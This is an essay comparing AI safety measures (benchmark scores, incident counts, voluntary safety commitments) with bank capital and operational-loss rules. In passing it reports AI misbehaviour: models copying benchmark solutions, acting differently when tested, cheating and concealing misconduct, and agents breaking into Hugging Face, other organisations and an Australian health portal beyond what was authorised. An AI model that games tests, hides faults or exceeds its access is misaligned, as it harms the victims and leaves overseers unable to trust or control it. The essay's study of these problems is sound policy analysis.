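The models' training data also contained some of the answers. The tasks come from public code that many developers use to train models, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of certain tasks or their solutions. Gemini did so from a task's identifier alone. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description.

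OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks. Engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks counted 249. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

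That estimate would leave roughly 510 sound tasks, yet the best model passed about 587, so at least 75 of its passes must have been on broken tasks. Some broken tasks have checks so lax that they accept an incomplete fix. The model may also have passed some by copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

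OpenAI competes on these tests, so it isn't a neutral judge of them, but it published examples that other people can check. The faults also affect safety decisions, because the company uses coding scores to track capabilities under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Checks that reject correct work make a model look less capable than it is, while leaked answers make it look more capable, and the two errors may not cancel out.

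### What a high or low score means for risk

Tests also become less useful once a model gets nearly everything right, because the score can't show how much further its abilities go. Besides its 100% on ExploitBench, Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. A much better successor would get nearly the same scores. Capital ratios don't have this problem, because a bank at 25% is visibly better capitalised than one at 15%.

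Low scores can reassure a regulator if the testers tried hard to get the most out of the model. High scores are harder to interpret. UK AISI's simulated network has no active defenders, and models face no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gives it access. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so its score may not predict what it does in ordinary use.

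Developers' incentives also differ between tests. A company that wants customers will choose the harness and spending limit that produce the highest coding score. The same company would benefit from a low score on a weapons test, and could get one by using a poor harness or giving the model too little time. Banks always want their capital ratios to look higher, so supervisors know to expect errors that overstate them.

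### Repeating a published result

To repeat a test, an outsider needs the tasks and all the settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation. Even when it does, people can overlook them. Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and admitted that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

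Even one institute's figures can change between reports. UK AISI first gave Mythos Preview a success rate of 73% on expert-level tasks, and a later report gave 68.6%. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but UK AISI's next account gave 3 of 10. Differences this small could come from new runs, changed tasks or a different version of the model. But under a legal limit of 70%, Mythos Preview would have been above the limit in the first report and below it in the second.

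Publishing everything would make scores easier to check but spoil the tests, because developers could train on the tasks, deliberately or by accident. ARC Prize compromises by publishing its testing code and some of the games while restricting access to the ones it uses for the main score. A bank's KM1 template doesn't involve this trade-off, because publishing the formula for a capital ratio doesn't help a bank raise the ratio without adding capital or cutting risk-weighted assets.

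### One public tester for several developers

A public body can keep its tasks private and still produce comparable scores by testing every developer's models on them. This is the closest AI equivalent to the exercise in which many banks rated the same borrowers. The best example is UK AISI's 32-step network test. In AISI's later tests, GPT-5.5 finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10.

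The second result is twice the first, but it doesn't establish that Mythos Preview is better at this task. If both models had a 45% chance of finishing any attempt, their results would still differ by three or more attempts out of ten about a quarter of the time. UK AISI would need about 40 attempts per model to reliably detect a real difference between 30% and 60%. The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of finished attacks because it also counts partial progress. The earlier version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

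Some gaps are much larger. The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. None of Kimi K3's attacks reached the most severe level, full control of the target system, while the American models reached it on 20 of 41 tasks. A difference this large cannot plausibly be due to chance.

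Giving models the same tests also let UK AISI estimate how far models that anyone can download lag behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, with ten attempts per model, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

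A shared test removes differences between testers, but it can still favour some developers. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a generic harness can lower the score of a model trained to rely on its stored reasoning. UK AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the downloadable models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. UK AISI also needs developers' cooperation to test closed models before release, whereas Switzerland's supervisor could order Credit Suisse to hand over its figures.

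### The international network's joint exercises

Governments founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members include the UK, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU (full list in UK AISI, 2026). The network has run joint tests, mainly to improve testing methods, and these tests did not produce a ranking of developers.

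The first exercise took place in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025). Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and institutes from six other members took part. Multilingual safety is a sensible subject for a joint test, because one institute is unlikely to have speakers of every language people will use with a model.

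The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. UK AISI describes the aim as common best practice for testing them. The participants divided the work into strands, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity strand.

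The exercises contributed to shared guidance. Network members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025 and reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing, according to CAISI (2026), which had drafted its own best practices for such tests. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July, covers, for example, defining a test's objective before choosing the test. The network's guidance explains how to test but sets no score that a model should stay below. Basel Committee members went further after their portfolio exercises by limiting what banks could do with their models.

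The EU may eventually turn shared methods into requirements. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expected that outside evaluators' methods "may be inconsistent" at first, and promised to take this into account when enforcing the AI Act. The AI Office will work on a common approach if necessary, and since August 2026 it has also had the power to evaluate models itself. The Commission may one day use benchmarks to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, but this would only determine whether the Act's rules for such models apply.

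### How developers decide that a model is dangerous

Developers' safety frameworks set capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. Whether a model has reached a level is a judgement based on many pieces of evidence. For example, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol against the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR had three time horizons for the model and trusted none of them. It still concluded that the model was below the level, because other scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

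METR also considered the model's behaviour. It had seen the model cheat and conceal misconduct, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents, because this suggested that the company would notice worse ones. METR added that it might worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to hide them. On this reasoning, a better score for good behaviour could be a bad sign, and that would be hard to build into a numerical limit.

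In an earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR took a similar approach and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, partly because OpenAI had not changed the model's architecture or training incentives in ways that mattered for the risk. The top of the range is almost five times the bottom, so it would have been unclear whether the model met a cut-off set anywhere between them.

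This use of judgement is defensible while tests are so unreliable. A fixed cut-off on SWE-bench Pro would have relied on a test in which nearly a third of the tasks were broken. But outsiders can't easily tell a careful judgement from a convenient one, and the company that makes it also wants to sell the model. Outside evaluators only partly reduce this problem. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review didn't alter its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Bank supervisors don't need a bank's approval to publish the individual capital requirement they set for it.

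### Evaluation scores and the five tests

1. The same facts give the same number only if one tester uses the same tasks and settings each time, and even then the scores vary by chance. Between testers, the harness or the marking rule can move the score more than a new generation of models does.
2. Scores are scaled to size, because a percentage means the same for a start-up as for Google. This is the one test that they pass without much difficulty, provided that the spending limit is the same for both.
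3. Outsiders can test any model that they can download, if they also have the tasks. For closed models they depend on access from the developer, and on tasks that testers often have to keep secret.
4. Scores move with one part of the risk, which is what the model could do in the wrong hands, until the test is too easy. Safeguards usually don't affect them. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so a developer with excellent safeguards and one with none could get the same score. A score of this kind resembles a bank's risk-weighted assets, without the capital that the bank holds against them.
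5. No frontier AI law sets a maximum score, and developers' own capability levels describe abilities in words. Regulators could add a number, but they would have to fix the harness, spending limit and marking rule along with it, or a developer could meet the limit by testing its model badly.

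## AI incident counts and bank operational loss data

AI incident counts seem a firmer basis for a safety rule than evaluation scores, because incidents have already happened. Evaluation scores measure what a model might do, so people can argue about whether the test was realistic. As a precedent, banks record their operational losses, which come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. In some countries, a bank with a record of high losses has to hold more capital.

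### How Basel turns losses into a capital requirement

The calculation starts with the bank's size. Its business indicator combines income and expenses from interest, services and trading, averaged over three years, because a bank that does more business has more that can go wrong. The Basel Committee takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. The result is the business indicator component (BIC). For a bank with a business indicator of €2 billion:

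BIC = (€1bn × 12%) + (€1bn × 15%) = €270 million

The bank's own record then moves this figure up or down:

Capital = BIC × ILM

ILM = ln( e − 1 + (LC ÷ BIC)^0.8 )

ILM is the internal loss multiplier, ln is the natural logarithm, and e is about 2.718. LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. If those losses average €18 million a year, the bank's LC is €270 million, the same as its BIC. The multiplier is then 1, and the bank needs €270 million in capital.

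| Average annual losses | LC | ILM | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | 0.54 | €146 million |
| €18 million | €270 million | 1.00 | €270 million |
| €36 million | €540 million | 1.24 | €335 million |
| €180 million | €2,700 million | 2.08 | €562 million |

Doubling the losses raises the requirement by about a quarter, and multiplying them by ten roughly doubles it. The bank multiplies the requirement by 12.5 and adds the product to its risk-weighted assets, the denominator of its capital ratio. Moving from the second row to the third therefore adds about €814 million to the denominator, although the bank hasn't made any new loans.

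### What banks have to record

A loss counts if it is at least €20,000 after subtracting recoveries the bank has received, such as insurance payments. Supervisors may raise this threshold to €100,000 for banks with a business indicator above €1 billion. The loss includes legal fees and repairs, but not the cost of upgrading a system afterwards.

The Basel Committee sorts operational losses into seven types: internal fraud, external fraud, employment and workplace safety, dealings with clients, damage to physical assets, system failures, and mistakes in processing transactions. For each event, the bank records when it happened (if known), when the bank discovered it, and when the bank entered the loss in its accounts. The bank assigns the loss to a year by the third date. If a bank sets aside €1 million for a lawsuit in 2018 and settles it for €1.2 million in 2019, it records a loss of €1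 million for 2018 and €0.2 million for 2019. An auditor can check both amounts against the profit and loss account.

The Committee also treats losses with the same root cause as a single event. Suppose criminals steal customer data from a bank and use it to defraud 100 customers, and the bank repays each of them €15,000. Each loss would fall below the threshold if counted separately, but together they add €1.5 million to the record. The grouping matters only because of the threshold, since the formula adds up the money lost and does not use the number of events.

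### Why some countries ignore the loss record

The Basel standard lets a country set the multiplier at 1 for all its banks. ORX, an association whose members pool data on operational losses, lists Australia, the EU and the UK among the jurisdictions that do this. There, the bank in the example needs €270 million in capital whether it loses nothing or €180 million a year. Canada, Switzerland and Singapore use the loss record, and India's rules do too. In the United States, a September 2024 proposal left the loss record out.

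The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority gave three reasons, according to ORX's summary. First, capital rises too slowly as losses grow, so the regulator prefers to adjust the requirement for each bank individually. Second, the largest losses are rare and unlike each other, so one does little to predict the next. Third, a ten-year average gives an old loss the same weight as a recent one. If the example bank paid a single fine of €180 million, its average would rise from €18 million to €36 million, and it would need an extra €65 million of capital until the fine dropped out of the ten-year window.

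These are good reasons, but the decision also suits the banks. In a 2023 analysis of its loss data, ORX found that the multiplier would typically be above 1, so fixing it at 1 lowers most banks' capital requirements. Banks with a business indicator above €1 billion must still publish their total losses for each of the ten years, even where those losses don't affect their capital requirements.

### What the AI databases count

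The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects published reports of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a case, which editors review and number. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, bringing the numbering to 1618. Based on the numbering in earlier roundups, it added 101 from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January and 109 from February to April.

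The latest batch of entries is up 36%, but Atherton warns against reading such batches as a measure of how often harm occurred. He had noticed manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, and without those 15 the rise would be 22%. Other entries were added late, such as Incident 1546, which concerns Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey in February 2023.

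Each entry counts as one incident, however serious. Incident 1492 is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. Incident 1503 is about a name-reading system that reportedly skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona. Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, while two delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters have separate entries.

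The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because software compiles it from news reports. It listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and in practice the category is broad. The November hazards include a German official's forecast that AI may eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components for data centres. The incidents include Claude's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered.

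Even the OECD's total count of incidents and hazards is unstable. A copy of its page whose newest entry was from 14 September showed about 17,629, and a copy with an entry from 16 September showed about 17,048. The AI Incident Database also revises its figures, including those for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

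The OECD has tried to standardise incident reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of rights. It lists 29 items for a report. Seven are compulsory, including a description, the type of harm and its severity on a scale from "hazard" to "disaster". The date, the company that built the system and any estimate of the damage are optional, so a report could follow the framework without including any figures that could be totalled.

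### Duties to report to the authorities

AI incident databases depend on what journalists find, whereas lawmakers want companies to report incidents themselves. The main reporting duties differ in what they cover and how quickly a company must act.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Now, for signatories |
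| | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | |
| | Deaths | 10 days | |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Now |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |

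Under the Code, the developer sends an update every four weeks after the first report and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, as summarized in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the reports must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause.

The rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, are in a separate part of the AI Act, which sends incident reports to national authorities. The start dates for these rules have been postponed, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the new ones. The European Commission says in its draft guidance that it wants these reports to match the OECD's framework. This would make the reports easier to compare, but the framework's optional fields would limit how much.

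California's definition is the narrowest. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury that results from tampering with a model's parameters or from a developer losing control of the model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer could therefore have to report a serious breach of another company's systems to the EU within five days but not to California.

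None of these rules makes companies publish individual reports. Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The summary would be the first official count, but nobody could use it to compare developers.

### Counting the breaches of 2026

Three disclosures in 2026 show how much an incident total depends on the counting rule. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. This is one incident if counted by victim and about 700 if counted by participating agent. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows a count of one but doesn't specify where a series ends.

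Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Under the Basel rule on root causes, the breaches would count as one event if the same mistake caused all three, and as up to three events if each test had its own fault. Determining which count is correct would require access to Anthropic's internal records.

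The remaining case began in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it learned of this only in August and found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It told the Australian government in September. A quarterly count would put the incident in the second quarter if it used the date of the breach, and in the third if it used the date OpenAI discovered it. A report published in July would have missed it. The OECD monitor's entry for the breach is dated 10 November, the day the prime minister announced a new AI regulator in response.

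These disclosures add up to three incidents if each disclosure counts as one, five if each breached organisation does, and more than 700 if each agent does. The choice of unit also changes how the two companies rank. Anthropic has more breached organisations, with three to OpenAI's two, but OpenAI's record is far worse by number of agents involved.

The companies could also choose what to disclose. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting had so far been their decision. Australia accepted all the recommendations of its review in November and plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. The prime minister described mandatory reporting as one of the recommendations, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes wording that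 only asks the government to "consider" it.

### What the AI counts lack

| | Bank operational losses | AI incident databases | Reports to AI authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the total adds up | Euros | Events | Events |
| Measure of size to compare it with | Business indicator | None | None |
| Who has to report | Every bank above a set size | Nobody | Developers covered by the law |
| Record to check it against | The bank's accounts | News reports | The developer's own files |
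| What the public sees | Ten yearly totals | Every entry | Little or nothing |

Banks record operational losses in money, so a €180 million fine adds far more to the total than a €50,000 processing mistake. A count of AI incidents gives them all equal weight. Globaïa's *Real-world incident record* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who felt that it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Others may find that exaggerated, but a database counts the attack as one incident, the same as the skipped names in Arizona.

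Copying the banks' solution wouldn't work well, however. A bank records only what an event costs the bank itself. If it misleads its customers and never has to compensate them, it records no loss. This makes sense for capital rules, which are meant to keep the bank solvent, but most of the harm from an AI model falls on people other than its developer. The break-in at the Australian portal may have cost OpenAI very little. Regulators would have to estimate the victims' losses, and for deaths or violations of rights they would first have to agree on a monetary value.

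AI incident counts also lack a measure of size, which is just as serious. Suppose one developer's agents work for 10 million hours in a year and cause ten incidents, while another's work for 1 million hours and cause four. The first has more incidents, but the second has four times the rate. Developers don't publish their agents' working hours in any common form. Banks' measure of size is precise enough that the Basel Committee amended the rules in March 2026 to settle how rental income from investment properties counts towards it, according to A&O Shearman's *BCBS finalises technical amendment to Basel framework* (2026).

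A rising incident count is hard to interpret without a denominator. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reported AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed that of 2024 by October. AI use also grew very quickly in those years, so the risk per use may have risen or fallen. The OECD finds that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news, but that figure mostly measures what journalists choose to write about, since it falls whenever they write more about new products or share prices.

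### When better detection looks like worse safety

Suppose two developers each have ten breaches in a year. One monitors its agents closely and reports the nine breaches it finds, while the other finds only two. A law that allowed five reported incidents a year would punish the first developer but not the second, giving both a reason to monitor less. METR, by contrast, found OpenAI's own reports of misconduct somewhat reassuring.

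Banks have a similar incentive, but their accounts limit how far they can act on it. When a bank loses €1 million to fraud, the money is gone whether or not anyone investigates. A trader can hide a loss for years, but it comes out when somebody has to pay. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation, its developer's accounts show no such loss. The evidence is in the victim's systems, so the victim may notice first. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

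The Basel rules can also require banks with poor loss records to hold more capital. A bank with a business indicator of €2 billion and average losses of €5 million would have a multiplier of 0.73 and need about €197 million. If its records don't meet the Committee's standards, it must hold at least €270 million, about €73 million more. Under this rule alone, a bank with average losses above €18 million would need less capital if its records were poor, which is why supervisors may also set its multiplier above 1. Banks need their supervisor's approval to exclude a loss from their records, and must publish the number and total value of their exclusions.

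Fixing the multiplier at 1 also removes the incentive to hide losses, because a bank's loss record no longer affects its capital requirement, though supervisors and investors can still read it. An AI regulator could likewise collect incident reports without setting a limit, and it would probably get more honest reports. But the count would then no longer show whether anyone had complied with a standard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system, and the other choices depend heavily on it. For example, a system meant for learning should encourage reports of near misses, which a system meant for punishment would discourage.

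The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses the detection problem. Developers that sign it must look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them. This gives the AI Office something to compare with a developer's own reports. These measures won't reveal breaches that neither the victim nor the press has noticed. No AI rule yet treats a developer with weak monitoring as if it had a bad record.

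### Incident counts and the five tests

1. The same facts don't give the same number. The breaches disclosed in 2026 add up to three, five or more than 700, and none of the definitions in use settles which is right. The Basel rule on root causes would help, though it needs access to the developer's records.
2. The count isn't scaled to size. A developer with a hundred times as many users will tend to have more incidents even if its models are safer.
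3. Outsiders can check a single entry in a public database by reading the reports behind it. They can't check whether the list is complete, and they can't see most of what companies tell the authorities.
4. The count moves with the risk only loosely, because it also rises with use, press attention and better monitoring. The British regulator's doubts about old bank losses apply even more to AI. Developers replace their models within months, so a ten-year record would mostly describe models that nobody uses any more. A rare catastrophe wouldn't appear in the record until it had happened.
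5. No law sets a maximum number of incidents. Companies can break the law by reporting late, which is at least easy to measure, but the deadlines generally run from when the company learns of an incident. A two-month delay in noticing, like the one in the Australian case, wouldn't by itself count as late. Incidents can still have other consequences, such as the pauses in training that followed some of those in 2026, but the companies decided on those themselves.

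## AI safety commitments that have no number

Training compute, evaluation scores and incident counts all make poor compliance metrics, and the main AI safety commitments hardly depend on them. Companies have instead promised to take "appropriate" steps, reduce risks "adequately" and keep them at "acceptable" levels, and each company usually decides what these words mean.

### What the companies promised

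In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their models' weights (the trained parameters) from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and audio, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". It is unclear whether a slightly larger budget would satisfy that, or whether the teams would need a veto over product launches.

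Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they agreed to assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless "adequately mitigated", and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The last promise resembles a capital minimum, except that each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards. The equivalent in banking would be for each bank to choose its own minimum ratio and its own definition of capital.

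Companies put these thresholds in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels".

Europe's rules are more precise in some respects. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*), and the Code of Practice turns that phrase into fixed deadlines. The Code sets no comparable number for the main question of whether a model's risks are acceptable. Instead, the developer has to make the case to the AI Office that they are.

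The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Anyone could check whether a company has appointed an auditor and set up a committee, but as with Korea's independent directors, that wouldn't reveal how freely the auditor and committee members act.

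A voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models supports an executive order of 2 June 2026, but the government has kept the framework confidential. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to release it.

| Commitment | What compliance turns on | What an outsider would need to find a breach |
|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | For example, whether a company has empowered its safety team | The team's budget, and a record of launches it delayed or stopped |
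| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Whether the company has "adequately mitigated" a severe risk | Its threshold, its test results and evidence that the safeguards work |
| Safety frameworks | Whether risks are at "acceptable levels" | The same records, and a level that the company stated in advance |
| EU Code of Practice | Whether the developer's reasons for accepting a risk are good ones | The full model report |
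| White House accord, 2026 | Whether the controls and the auditor are any good | The auditor's findings and terms of appointment |

Little of the information needed to check these commitments is public. Brundage and colleagues think some of it should stay confidential, and they would give auditors access to model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews. By contrast, an analyst can check a bank's CET1 ratio from two rows of its public KM1 disclosure.

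### Scores for the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They scored the 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

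Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. Random guessing with the same share of yeses as the final scores would produce agreement on about half. The whole team resolved the disagreements through discussion. The researchers attribute them mainly to the vague wording of the pledges and the uneven detail in companies' documents. Two analysts would hardly ever disagree about whether a bank's published CET1 ratio exceeds 4.5%.

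The scores also varied greatly between commitments. Labelling AI-made content had the highest average, 92.2%, partly because companies that make no image or audio models passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%. Protecting model weights had the lowest average, which the paper gives as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% fits its company scores. Three companies met two of the three indicators, eleven met none, and the other two must have met one each, so the companies met 8 of a possible 48.

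A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. Companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Some points were also easy to earn. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

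### Scores for safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets one of seven scores between 0% and 100%, and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

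None of the frameworks sets a probability of disaster above which the company would consider the risk too high. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but its framework doesn't specify whether it would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of that or only one in a million. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

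OpenAI does use a number for one danger, AI that speeds up its own development. The threshold is a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The fraction is exact, but people can disagree about what counts as a generational improvement. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3.

The most recent independent grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. For the section on safety frameworks, its reviewers used SaferAI's categories and some of SaferAI's evidence but gave their own grades.

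| | White House pledges (Wang and colleagues) | Text of the framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | B– |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C+ |
| Google | 76.7% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | C– |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D |

All three sets of scores put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of the others, which suggests that they reflect real differences between companies. The absolute scores are much harder to use. OpenAI met 83% of the indicators for its White House pledges, but its safety framework earned a third of the available marks. Most of that gap comes from the different standards, because Wang and colleagues looked for minimal public evidence of each promise, while Stelling and colleagues compared frameworks with the practice of much older industries.

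Scorers disagree about whether Google or Meta ranks higher. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework describes specific threat scenarios, while Google's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, a website that rates companies on a wider range of conduct, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also preferred Google, even though they were grading frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues were. Companies revised their frameworks between those two assessments, so part of the difference may reflect the revisions. A one-point gap also means little when a scorer has to choose between 25% and 50% on a single criterion.

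The disagreement also reflects the raters' judgment. The institute lets its seven reviewers decide how much each indicator matters, averages their grades, and keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. In one visible case, some reviewers found little to evaluate in the whistleblowing records of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can challenge any of them.

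The raters aren't neutral either. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third in SaferAI's ranking. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's panel includes the founders of two advocacy groups. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but a company with a bad grade can blame the rater, which is much harder with a ratio.

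### Three disputed cases

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in late March 2025 and published its model card, a short account of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Critics accused Google of breaking its promise to report publicly on new models. Google replied that the release was experimental. Both sides accept the dates but disagree about whether the promise covers experimental releases. Google's defence is weak in substance, since people were already using the model. Lawmakers could have settled the question without measuring safety, by requiring the report on the day the public first gets access. SB 53 now requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model.

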